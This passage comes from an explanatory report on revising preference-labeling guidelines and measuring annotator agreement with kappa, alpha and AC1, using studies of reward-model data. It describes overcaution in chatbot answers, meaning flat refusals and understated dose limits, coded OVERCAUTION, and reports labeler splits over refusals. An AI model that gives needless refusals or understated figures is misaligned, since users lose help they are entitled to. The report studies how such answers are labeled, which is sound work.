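The pattern of disagreement also helps the team identify the problem. If the newcomers disagree with one another, the document probably doesn't settle the question. If they agree with one another but not with the original team, the document is clear enough but states a different rule from the one the team has been using. The team then has to decide which rule it wants.

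Nakamura and colleagues ran something close to a newcomer test on 14 tasks from published political science studies. Three students coded 100 texts for each task without training, discussion or outside information. Agreement between them, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric. Alpha was below 0.4 for half of the tasks.

These results don't show that the original codebooks were bad. The students had rebuilt the codebooks from descriptions in the articles, with help from a language model, so some details may have been lost. They also expect that a trained team would have agreed more. But the range gives some idea of how differently people can read a short written rule when they have nobody to ask.

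Outsiders often can't run a newcomer test because researchers don't publish the codebook. Conry-Murray and colleagues looked at every article from 2020 and 2021 in four psychology journals and found 200 in which people had coded open-ended material. Of these, 79 percent gave the statistic used to measure agreement. Only 36 percent provided a coding manual, and 23 percent provided one with enough detail.

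Teams of AI agents, like those in SCALE, need the same test. A fresh agent with only the final codebook would be a better judge of whether the text can stand alone than an agent that has just helped to discuss and revise it.

### Running the cycle on preference labels

A developer could run much the same cycle on its labeling guidelines. It would start with a pilot set of recent prompts, each with two answers, and have several labelers judge every pair independently. The labelers should record the winner, the codes they applied and the reason for their choice, so that the team can trace a disagreement to a particular rule.

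The pilot set needs a random sample to show how often the guidelines work. The developer can then add pairs that are likely to be difficult, and language models may help to find them. In the tasks where the students agreed relatively well, Nakamura and colleagues found that two of the 13 models, picked at random, would label a text differently about 8 percent of the time when the students were unanimous and 25 percent of the time when they were split. The developer should leave the difficult pairs out of the agreement figure because they would make the guidelines look worse than they are.

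Developers should number every version of the guidelines and record which version each label was made under. If a developer changes a rule halfway through labeling and pools all the labels, the reward model will average over the old rule and the new one. This is the same problem as in the tired user example, except that here the two readings come from the developer.

A change log keeps track of what each version was meant to fix. Tai and Li record the old wording, the new wording, the reason, the error that the change targets and the effect they expect. The fix for the understated dose limit might look like this:

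| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0 → 1.1 |
| Old wording | For a wrong figure, use INCORRECT |
| New wording | For a figure that could lead someone to take too much, use INCORRECT. For a limit below the official one, use OVERCAUTION |
| Reason | Under 1.0, an answer that understates the limit ranks below a flat refusal |
| Expected effect | Such answers no longer lose to refusals automatically. Labels for dangerously high figures stay the same |
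| Old items to relabel | Pairs in which a labeler marked either answer INCORRECT |

Writing down the expected effect of a change lets a team tell whether the change failed. Tai and Li make their planned changes one at a time and test each version on items they didn't use to choose or word the changes. They keep the model and its settings the same, so that any difference comes from the text. Human labelers are harder to hold constant because they learn from the first version. A developer could get around this by randomly assigning labelers to the old or new version and giving both groups the same new pairs.

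The change in the table also puts a flat refusal and an understated limit under the same code, OVERCAUTION, although the refusal gives the user nothing and the understated limit gives a false but safe figure. The guidelines have no rule for choosing between two OVERCAUTION answers, so labelers in the next round would probably disagree about which is better. This is one reason a single round is rarely enough.

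After changing a rule, the developer has to deal with the labels made under the old one. If labelers recorded their codes, the developer can search for the affected pairs and have people judge them again. If they recorded only the winner, someone has to read through the old pairs or have a language model look for likely cases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of a human-labeled pair at $0.10 to $0.70, so relabeling 5,000 pairs would cost $500 to $3,500. Pairs that need a doctor or a lawyer would cost far more. A developer that can't afford to relabel can drop the affected labels, which loses data but avoids mixing labels made under different rules.

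Developers can easily apply the newcomer test to feedback guidelines. When a vendor adds labelers, the developer can have them label new pairs before any training and compare their choices with those of experienced labelers. A model rater that hasn't seen the team's earlier discussions is also a newcomer, so developers can test each draft on several models at little cost. But a model may fill a gap in the guidelines with a plausible guess instead of asking about it. Wording that helps one model can also hurt another, as Tai and Li found with one of their revisions, so the final test should use the people or models that will do the actual labeling.

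A content-analysis team can stop revising its codebook, apart from occasional checks, once it starts coding the full collection. A developer whose model keeps changing has to keep revising its guidelines, so it would make sense to run a small test with each new batch of answers.

### Does revision improve the trained model?

There is very little direct evidence that revising labeling guidelines improves a reward model or chatbot. *Skywork-Reward-V2* has some of the most relevant results, but it tests guided labeling rather than guideline revision.

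The data was the main thing that changed over the project's eight rounds of labeling. In each round, the team trained a reward model and tested it on pairs that people had checked. For every pair the model got wrong, the team looked for up to eight similar pairs in a large unchecked pool. Language models then labeled those pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples.

The team also ran a smaller experiment on how much guidance human labelers need. The same people labeled three different sets of pairs under three conditions. In the simplest, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. In another, they also saw notes that a language model had written about each pair. These gave the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer should have and a guideline for judging that particular pair. Under the full protocol, labelers could also use search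 engines and language models, and they had to look up facts and have code run before choosing. The team then added each set of labels to its starting data and trained a reward model:

| Training data | Average score on reward model benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 |
| With labels from people who saw only the conversation and answers | 71.4 |
| With labels from people who also had notes and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 |
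| With labels made under the full protocol | 74.2 |

The notes and guidelines added 0.7 points. This is a weak result because the three sets of pairs weren't identical. Reward models the team had trained on these sets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points.

The full protocol added another 2.1 points, which is harder to dismiss, but it's unclear how much of this came from the written rules and how much from labelers' ability to look things up. A separate comparison suggests that looking things up mattered. People working without language models matched the project's checked labels on 81 percent of objective pairs and 76 percent of subjective ones. People working with language models matched them on 87 and 77 percent. The help made a difference mostly where there was a fact to check, although the checked labels came from a process that used the same tools.

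Other results from the project are stronger evidence for careful labeling in general. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data barely improved the reward model. In one experiment, filtering pairs with language models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, and adding human-checked examples to the models' instructions raised it by another 0.9.

The chatbot also seems to benefit. A small Llama model averaged 40.9 on four chatbot benchmarks when the team trained it with one of the new reward models, compared with 34.4 when trained with the best of the team's older ones. For a small Qwen model, the averages were 52.3 and 49.0. But the old and new reward models differed in much more than their guidelines, including how much data they learned from, so these gains are weak evidence for the value of any particular rule.

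To test the revision directly, a developer would randomly assign labelers to the old or the revised guidelines and have both groups label the same pairs. The developer would then train a reward model on each set of labels, use each reward model to train a copy of the same chatbot, and compare the two chatbots. The judges in that comparison shouldn't use either version of the guidelines, because judges following the revised version would tend to favor the chatbot trained with it.

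## How agreement is measured and what the numbers mean

After each test of a codebook, the team compares the coders' labels to decide whether they match well enough to start the real coding. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two coders label the same way. But coders who guess without reading the items will also agree some of the time. Two people who choose between two labels by tossing coins will agree on about half of all items, and two who each say "no" at random 95 percent of the time will agree on about 90 percent.

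### Three ways to allow for chance

Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond what random labeling at the same overall rates would produce. Most measures of it have the same form:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and below-chance agreement gives a negative number. The measures differ mainly in how they define chance agreement. In the table, *p* is a category's share of the labels.

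| Measure | How to calculate it | What counts as chance |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Matching items / all items | Nothing |
| Scott's pi | The formula above, with chance agreement as the sum of *p*² over all categories | Two labels drawn at random from a pool of both coders' labels |
| Cohen's kappa | The formula above, with chance agreement as the sum of *p* for coder 1 × *p* for coder 2 | Each coder guesses, but at their own usual rate for each category |
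| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement | Two labels drawn from the pool, without putting the first one back |

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two coders, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into two categories. Suppose the items are chatbot answers, and "yes" means the coder marked the answer OVERCAUTION.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
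|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meg | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Owen | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The calculation takes four steps:

1. Meg and Owen disagree on answers 1, 3, 6 and 9, so observed disagreement is 4/10, or 0.4.
2. Together they gave 20 labels, of which six are "yes" and fourteen are "no".
3. If someone draws two of these labels at random, the chance that they differ is (6/20 × 14/19) + (14/20 × 6/19), or about 0.442.
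4. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095.

Meg and Owen agree on 60 percent of the answers, which is hardly better than chance. Most of their agreement is on answers that neither marked. They agree on one of the five answers that at least one of them marked.

For the same labels, kappa is 0.091 and pi is 0.048. Pi and alpha differ here only because the sample is tiny, and with hundreds of items they are almost equal. Pi and kappa differ because Meg used the code twice and Owen used it four times. If each had used it three times and they had still agreed on six answers, kappa would also have been 0.048.

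At the same level of raw agreement, kappa is higher when coders use a category at different rates. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) calls this a serious flaw, because one coder applying a code much more readily than another is evidence that the coding is unreliable. The effect on kappa is small in most studies, but it is a reason to check how often each coder used each code.

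### Many labelers, missing labels and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa compares two coders who have both labeled every item. Preference labeling is rarely set up this way. A project may have dozens of labelers who each see a fraction of the pairs, and some pairs may get four labels while others get two.

Alpha works in this situation because it compares the labels within each item, regardless of who gave them. An item with three labels has three pairs to compare, and the calculation weights them so that each label counts once. An item with a single label is excluded because there is no other label to compare it with. In Krippendorff's larger example, four coders label 12 items, and 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. One item has only one label, which leaves 40 usable labels.

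Alpha can also take into account how far apart two labels are. For unordered categories, any two different labels count as a full disagreement. For ranks, the distance depends on how many labels fall between the two. For a rating scale, the analyst can use the squared difference, so that a 1 against a 2 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 4 counts as 9. For the same labels from the four coders, alpha is 0.743 if the analyst treats the labels as unordered categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as points on an even scale. Alpha rises because most of the disagreements are between neighboring values.

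Alpha can change a lot depending on whether the options are treated as ranked. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people judge whether newspaper articles portray a political challenger as a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Alpha is 0.76 if the four options are ranked and 0.48 if they are unordered, because the ranked version treats near misses as smaller disagreements, while the unordered version treats all disagreements the same. Either can be the right one to report, but a team should choose before it sees the results.

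### When 73 percent beats 92 percent

OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. If the two answers in each pair appear in random order, labelers should pick the first about half the time, so two labelers would agree by chance about half the time. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.46. Two labelers would reach 73 percent agreement if they saw the same clear winner in 46 percent of pairs and each tossed a coin for the other 54 percent. Their coins would match in half of those pairs, adding 27 percentage points.

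Now suppose two labelers check 1,000 answers for harmful content, and each flags 50 of them. They agree on 92 percent:

| | Second labeler flags it | Second labeler doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler flags it | 10 | 40 |
| First labeler doesn't | 40 | 910 |

Suppose two labelers each flag 5 percent of answers and agree on 92 percent of all answers. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5 percent, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. When one labeler flags an answer, the other flags it only one time in five. If the second labeler stopped reading and flagged nothing, percent agreement would rise to 95 percent and kappa would fall to 0.

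The same thing happens in real projects. In *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), two coders applied a set of categories to the same 30 items, and a category passed if its kappa was at least 0.60. One category, which made up 26.7 percent of their codes, passed with 86.7 percent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.66. Another, which made up 11.7 percent, had higher raw agreement, at 90 percent, but failed with a kappa of 0.53. These figures imply that one coder applied the second category to two items and the other applied it to five. If they had agreed on one more item, the category would have passed.

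Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement on rare categories. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which did better than kappa in a study of personality disorders, especially rare ones. For a yes-or-no flag, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of items flagged. For the harm flag, that is only 9.5 percent, so AC1 is about 0.91.

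The same set of labels therefore gives 0.16 or 0.91, depending on the statistic. The high figure is reasonable if the developer mainly wants to know that most answers are harmless. It would be badly misleading for training a model to recognize harm, because the labelers mostly flagged different answers. When a flag is rare, it is safest to publish the four counts in the table.

When a category is rare, some teams add more cases of it to the test sample. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) used two language models to code posts on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, for strong claims about identity. Only 5.7 percent of posts contained one, so the test used a sample in which the first model had put half the posts in this category. Kappa was 0.37, and the paper warns that this is not an estimate of agreement across the whole forum.

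Suppose two labelers each flag 80 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless ones, independently of each other. Their kappa is about 0.33 if 5 percent of the answers are harmful and about 0.58 if half are. The labelers are equally skilled in both cases, so a team can't compare kappas from samples with very different shares of harmful answers.

The way a team records preferences can change kappa. Suppose every pair has one answer from a new model and one from an old model, and each labeler chooses the new one 80 percent of the time. They agree on 73 percent of pairs. If the team records the choices as "first" or "second", chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.46, as before. If it records them as "new" or "old", chance agreement is 68 percent and kappa is only 0.16. The lower figure makes sense if the team wants to know whether labelers agree about particular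 answers, because a general preference for the new model would produce much of their agreement anyway.

### Where the thresholds come from

In 1977, the statisticians Landis and Koch published the best-known scale for interpreting these numbers. They called a kappa of up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis is stricter. It advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions if alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. Halpin also lists several guides that set a minimum of 0.8 or 0.9, and one that sets a minimum of 0.8 on 95 percent of the codes.

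These thresholds are conventions. Nobody derived them from how much damage a given amount of disagreement does, and Landis and Koch described their own divisions as arbitrary. A threshold also means little unless you know which statistic it applies to. With two equally common options, 80 percent raw agreement is a kappa of 0.6, so a team could meet a threshold of 0.8 on raw agreement and miss it on kappa.

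In *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) object to how teams use agreement thresholds. A team typically improves its coding until agreement reaches an arbitrary threshold, settles the remaining disagreements arbitrarily, and then ignores them in the analysis. They show that this can severely bias the results. Even with a kappa of 0.8, the remaining disagreements can matter, particularly if they all concern one kind of item.

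Halpin thinks the agreement threshold should depend on the purpose and suggests a higher one for research that will shape clinical trials. That seems right for preference labels too. A developer could accept a fairly low kappa on whether an answer is too chatty, but not on whether it contains a dangerous dose.

A team should also allow for uncertainty in its own figure. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend resampling the pairs of judgments at random thousands of times and calculating alpha each time. In their example with the newspaper articles, alpha was 0.76 and the resampled values mostly fell between 0.71 and 0.81. There was about a 1 percent chance that the true figure was below the 0.70 threshold and about a 95 percent chance that it was below the 0.80 threshold.

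### How well people agree on preferences

Agreement on preference labels is low by the standards of content analysis. The figures published in 2025 are no better than the InstructGPT project's figure from 2022, although the methods differ too much for a close comparison.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual labels behind two 2024 datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the difference between two answers' ratings served as the preference. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students labeled 720 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data, with two students labeling each pair.

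| Labels | Reported agreement | Landis and Koch's term |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 73%, or a kappa of 0.46 if chance is one half | Moderate |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Weighted kappa of 0.389 | Fair |
| MultiPref (2024) | Weighted kappa of 0.268 | Fair |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) | 59%, or a weighted kappa of 0.40 | Fair |

Weighted kappa is a version of kappa that, like alpha on a rating scale, counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

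The students judged the "quality" of answers under deliberately vague instructions that didn't explain how to interpret the word, so we can't infer much from their result about what detailed guidelines could achieve. They also rated each answer on its own at a different time. A student's ratings implied the same preference as their own direct comparison in only 60 percent of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.50. Some of this inconsistency is due to the change of task, but it suggests that two people could hardly have agreed very well with each other.

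Published datasets can also look more consistent than the labelers were. NVIDIA left pairs with high disagreement out of the original HelpSteer2 release, and Zhang and colleagues put them back. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the 13 percent of pairs on which the students disagreed most, weighted kappa for the strength of preference rose from 0.43 to 0.72. They take this as a sign that the remaining labels are of high quality, but deleting the worst disagreements almost guarantees a rise, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the students would agree on new pairs.

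#### Ties

The students could also answer that they had no preference, which they did about 20 percent of the time. If one student prefers answer A and the other has no preference, it isn't obvious whether they disagree. Dsouza and Kovatchev report 59 percent agreement if "no preference" has to match and 81 percent if it counts as agreeing with anything. A third option is to drop every pair in which either student had no preference. The published percentages are enough to estimate the result of that, and to correct all three figures for chance in the same way as Scott's pi:

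| How "no preference" counts | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a third answer that has to match | 59% | 36% | 0.36 |
| As agreeing with any answer | 81% | 68% | 0.40 |
| Not at all, because those pairs drop out | About 72% | 50% | About 0.45 |

Raw agreement rises from 59 to 81 percent under the generous rule, but the chance-corrected figures are fairly close together because that rule also makes it much easier to agree by accident. Anyone who reports agreement on preferences should therefore say how they counted ties, since a developer could get the higher raw figure from the same labels by switching rules.

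#### Strength of preference

Many labelers also rate how much better the winner is. If an analyst treats each rating as a separate category, "A is slightly better" and "A is much better" count as a full disagreement, even though both labelers chose A. NVIDIA's two vendors differed in this way. If their labelers had judged the same pairs, this difference alone could have made agreement look poor.

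Weighted measures avoid this but have a problem of their own. Suppose the scale runs from −2 (A is much better) to 2 (B is much better), and the analyst squares the differences:

| First labeler | Second labeler | Size of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | A is much better | 1 |
| A is much better | No preference | 4 |
| A is slightly better | B is slightly better | 4 |
| A is much better | B is much better | 16 |

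The second and third rows count equally, but if the developer trains only on which answer won, just the third is a contradiction. It makes sense to measure agreement on the labels in the form that training will use, and to report agreement on strength separately.

The strength scale can also change which dataset looks more divided. Zhang and colleagues found that labelers disagreed about the winner in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs with only ties and slight preferences. When they counted only pairs where each answer had at least one labeler who strongly preferred it, the order reversed, with 11 percent for MultiPref and 15 percent for HelpSteer2.

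### What one overall figure hides

Suppose two labelers assign one code to each of 1,000 answers. They agree that 450 are WORDY and that 450 have no problem. The other 100 give a dose limit below the official one. The guidelines don't make clear whether that is INCORRECT or OVERCAUTION, so each labeler picks one of the two at random. They will agree on about half of these, and so on about 950 answers in total. Chance agreement is 41 percent, which makes kappa about 0.92, or "almost perfect". A developer who looked only at kappa would approve the guidelines, even though labelers choose between INCORRECT and OVERCAUTION at random.

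The Manifesto Project, which produces one of political science's most widely used datasets, has coded nearly 4,000 election manifestos from more than 50 countries. A coder divides each manifesto into short statements and assigns each statement to one of 56 categories. Researchers use the results to place parties on a left-right scale. But almost every manifesto had only one coder, so the dataset couldn't show whether another coder would have made the same choices.

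According to Benoit's (2011) lecture slides, *Day 3*, the project tested its coders by comparing the percentage of statements in a training document that a coder put in each category with the official percentages. This is a weak test, because the percentages can match even if the coder and the official version put completely different statements in each category.

Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, ran a better test. They asked trained coders to recode sample manifestos from the project and compared the results with the official codes. An early version of the experiment had 17 tests on a British text and 12 on one from New Zealand. The texts were already divided into statements, so disagreement could come only from the choice of category.

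They measured agreement for each category and estimated a misclassification matrix, a table that shows which categories coders chose for the statements in each official category. If coders often put one category's statements into one particular other category, the boundary between the two is probably unclear. If they spread the statements across many categories, the original category itself may be the problem. Mikhaylov and colleagues concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" and that the project should greatly simplify its scheme. A later paper by a team that included all three, *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016), put much of the blame on the scheme's complexity and the uncertain boundaries between many of its categories.

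It is easy to see how coders could confuse them. Benoit (2012), in *Day 6*, another set of slides, includes the official codes for part of the New Zealand text. Four statements in a row are about work:

| Statement, in summary | Official category | Effect on the left-right score |
|---|---|---|
| People without jobs are a waste of productive effort | Productivity: Positive | None |
| The party supports full employment | Economic Goals | None |
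| It supports the dignity of labour | Labour Groups: Positive | Moves it left |
| It rejects unemployment as a tool of economic management | Labour Groups: Positive | Moves it left |

A careful coder could easily put the last statement under Economic Goals, like the one about full employment. The left-right score is the percentage of statements in 13 right-wing categories minus the percentage in 13 left-wing ones. Confusing two left-wing categories doesn't affect the score. Miscoding 1 percent of the statements from a left-wing category as neutral shifts it by 1 point, and miscoding them as right-wing shifts it by 2. An overall kappa counts all these mistakes equally.

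The errors didn't cancel out. In one set of results in Benoit's slides, the official codes gave a text a score of 25.2 on a scale from −100 to 100, while the median coder's score was 5.96. Random mistakes would pull a score toward zero, because a coder guessing at random would choose left-wing and right-wing categories equally often. But coders would have had to pick about three quarters of their categories at random to cause a drop this large. It seems more likely that many of them made the same mistakes.

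High agreement within a team doesn't rule this out. Tarouco, Madeira and Vieira (2022), in *Manifestos and ideology*, applied the project's scheme to six Brazilian manifestos without taking its training. Their pairwise kappas were 0.66, 0.68 and 0.88. But they left an average of 6.35 percent of each text uncoded, compared with 1.61 percent in the project's version, and put 2.77 percent under "Freedom and democracy", compared with 6.88 percent. One possible reason is that the project's trainers told coders to avoid the uncoded category. The two teams also divided the texts differently, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the categories.

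A single agreement figure is even less informative for preference labels, which have no category names. InstructGPT's 73 percent could mean that labelers found almost every pair somewhat difficult, or that they agreed on 96 percent of one half of the pairs and 50 percent of the other. In the second case, a developer could keep the guidelines for the first half and revise the rest. To find out which is true, the developer has to break the figure down by type of prompt, such as medical questions, code and poems, and by any problem codes the labelers recorded.

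## How to find the cause of a disagreement

Suppose a developer breaks down its agreement figures and finds that its labelers disagree mostly about medical questions. It still doesn't know what to change, because that depends on why they disagree. It needs better prompts if the prompts are unclear, and a new rule if the guidelines don't cover a case. If the labelers want different things from a medical answer, a new rule would make their labels match, but their preferences would still differ.

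### The item, the instructions and the person

Researchers usually trace disagreement to the item, the instructions or the person labeling. Jiang and de Marneffe took this scheme from a 2015 paper by Aroyo and Welty and used it in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022). The people who labeled their data had read two statements and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

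| Source | Statements | Why people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A speaker says that a venue isn't large enough and that about 40,000 people squeezed in. Does it follow that it doesn't hold many people? | "Many" has no fixed meaning. Three of five people said it follows, and two saw a contradiction |
| Instructions | Jahangir's wife built something for her father, who was Mughal prime minister. Does it follow that Jahangir was Mughal prime minister? | The guidelines didn't make clear whether to assume a single prime minister. Of 100 people, 24 said it follows, 31 saw a contradiction and 45 said neither |
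| Person | 58 percent of a hospital company's beds are empty. Does it follow that 58 percent are empty, "said the report"? | Nothing mentions a report, but many people ignore small additions. Three of five people said it follows, as did 97 of 100 in a later round |

These sources of disagreement overlap. An instruction to assume a single prime minister would settle the question about Jahangir without changing the statements. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, likewise notes that a text can be clear with one set of labels and ambiguous with another. Asking what change would remove a disagreement is therefore more useful than asking which source caused it.

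Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest running a small pilot and asking whether any disagreement came from an error in the task's design or an ambiguity in its categories. They also suggest asking whether a clearer task would settle the disagreement or whether people have to rely on their own judgment.

### What repeat labels can show

Ordinary preference labels can't separate even very different causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved this for anonymous labels where people have to pick A or B. In each of these situations, the vote splits evenly:

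| Situation | Two different labelers disagree | One labeler's two answers differ | Labelers who would choose a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random from one occasion to the next | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half of the labelers always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 100% |

More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the vote would stay at 50-50 in every case. A developer needs repeat labels to detect a lasting split and a tie option to detect when annotators have no preference.

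Saravanan and colleagues also derive a formula for less extreme cases. Let *p* be one labeler's chance of picking A on any occasion, and *m* the average of *p* over all labelers. Two randomly chosen labelers disagree with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*). A labeler asked the same question twice gives different answers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over labelers. The first figure exceeds the second by twice the variance of *p*. This gap is zero if all labelers have the same *p* and 0.5 if half always pick A and half always pick B.

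In the example of the tired user, 70 of 100 labelers picked the referral, so two labelers chosen at random disagree 42 percent of the time. If labelers who see the pair again change their answer 10 percent of the time, then 10 of those 42 points come from labelers' own inconsistency and the other 32 come from lasting differences between people.

Measuring this for a single pair takes many labels. Suppose a developer wants to be 95 percent sure of its diagnosis, and the true values lie 0.1 from its cutoffs. Saravanan and colleagues' proven worst-case guarantee would then require more than 15,000 people to label one pair twice. In their simulations, 64 or fewer repeats were enough, but the simulations also used 512 ordinary labels and one label with a tie option for each repeat. Few projects could collect that many labels for one pair. A developer could instead average over many similar pairs,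 such as those from all its medical prompts, because the formula also holds for averages.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test. Ten participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent when they had first called the answer much better (74 percent) than when they had called it slightly better (59 percent), though in such a small sample the gap could be chance. Because participants judged only answers to their own questions, the test doesn't measure how much they would have disagreed with one another.

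Other work suggests this much inconsistency isn't unusual. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which people answered inconsistently about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that typical labelers often gave conflicting scores to similar prompts, so some labelers may not hold a stable preference.

Repeat labels don't show why a disagreement persists. A labeler who has misunderstood the word "harmful" will give the same stable labels as one who understands the developer's definition and rejects it. To tell the two apart, a developer has to ask the labelers for their reasons or change the instructions.

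### What reasons and changed instructions can show

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "In what year did Malaysia become independent?" to show how a single winning answer can hide a reasonable alternative. The answer is 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for Malaysia, which at the time also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A labeler's written reason can show which one they had in mind.

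Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, and why. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. For 79 percent of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the answers. This is weak evidence of several valid readings, because participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce a figure of about 80 percent. The figure mainly shows that people are often happy with more than one answer, which they can't express when forced to choose one. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of different readings.

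Reasons can also help a team improve its rules. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six language models apply an early codebook to 6,595 statements from tutoring sessions, then picked out statements on which the models strongly disagreed. In one condition, experts labeled these statements and explained their choices, and a language model used the explanations to revise the codebook. Models using the revised codebook matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9 percent of the time. When experts instead answered general questions about the disputed cases, the best match rate was 60.5 percent.

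The codebook that the experts had revised over six months reached only 57.8 percent. This comparison probably favors the new codebooks, because language models both wrote and applied them. The experts had discussed their own codebook every week and could fill its gaps from memory.

A developer can test a suspected gap more directly by having people label the same items under different instructions. In the tired user example, the developer could give a random half of the labelers a rule that referral comes before reassurance. If nearly all of them pick the referral while the other half still splits 70-30, a rule can settle the case. This doesn't show that the rule is good, since an instruction to always pick the shorter answer would also end most disagreements.

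Disagreement that remains after a team revises its guidelines may still come from a gap in them, though some teams assume it must be a genuine difference of judgment. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that clarified its guidelines on about 50 pilot items and then had five people label each item. All five labels differed in only about 1 percent of cases, which the paper takes as a sign that unclear guidelines weren't the main cause of disagreement. But a rule with two possible readings would split five people into two groups, not five, so the rarity of five-way splits doesn't rule out a gap in the guidelines.

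Some mistakes are easier to find because they make the labels logically inconsistent. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats such labels as errors and removes them, but keeps differences of degree, as when one person calls a pair of answers "good" and "normal" and another calls them "good" and "bad". By the same reasoning, a labeler who rates answer A higher and then picks B has probably made a mistake.

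### What people disagree about in preference data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2024) classifies disagreements about chatbot answers by cause. The researchers read 100 pairs of answers from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, all of which labelers had disagreed on, and developed a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes.

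| Type | What labelers seemed to disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Which of several reasonable readings of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
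| Refusal | Whether the request is beyond the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | An answer that complies against one that refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | Two different ways to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Error | Mistakes, invented facts and broken output | 14% | 24% |

A MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other 53, and people could reasonably prefer either.

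Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table partly supports this, but it shows how the answers differed, which isn't necessarily why people disagreed. Answers probably also differ in length in many pairs where labelers agree, and the analysis didn't include those pairs for comparison. Labelers could also have split over length because the guidelines had no clear rule about it. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

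#### How reward models treat split pairs

The same project trained reward models on these datasets and tested them on 500 new examples from each. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings from labels that combined several people's judgments. It put this much distance between the two answers' scores:

| Pairs | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Labelers agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
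| Labelers disagreed | 1.22 |
| Some labelers strongly preferred A and others strongly preferred B | 1.34 |
| Most labelers saw a tie | 0.86 |

The model scored two responses nearly as far apart when people strongly disagreed about them as when people agreed. A small difference in score is therefore a poor way to find divided pairs. Given one strongly divided pair and one agreed pair chosen at random, the standard reward models would give the divided pair the smaller difference less than half the time. Training on all the individual labels instead of the combined ones didn't fix this.

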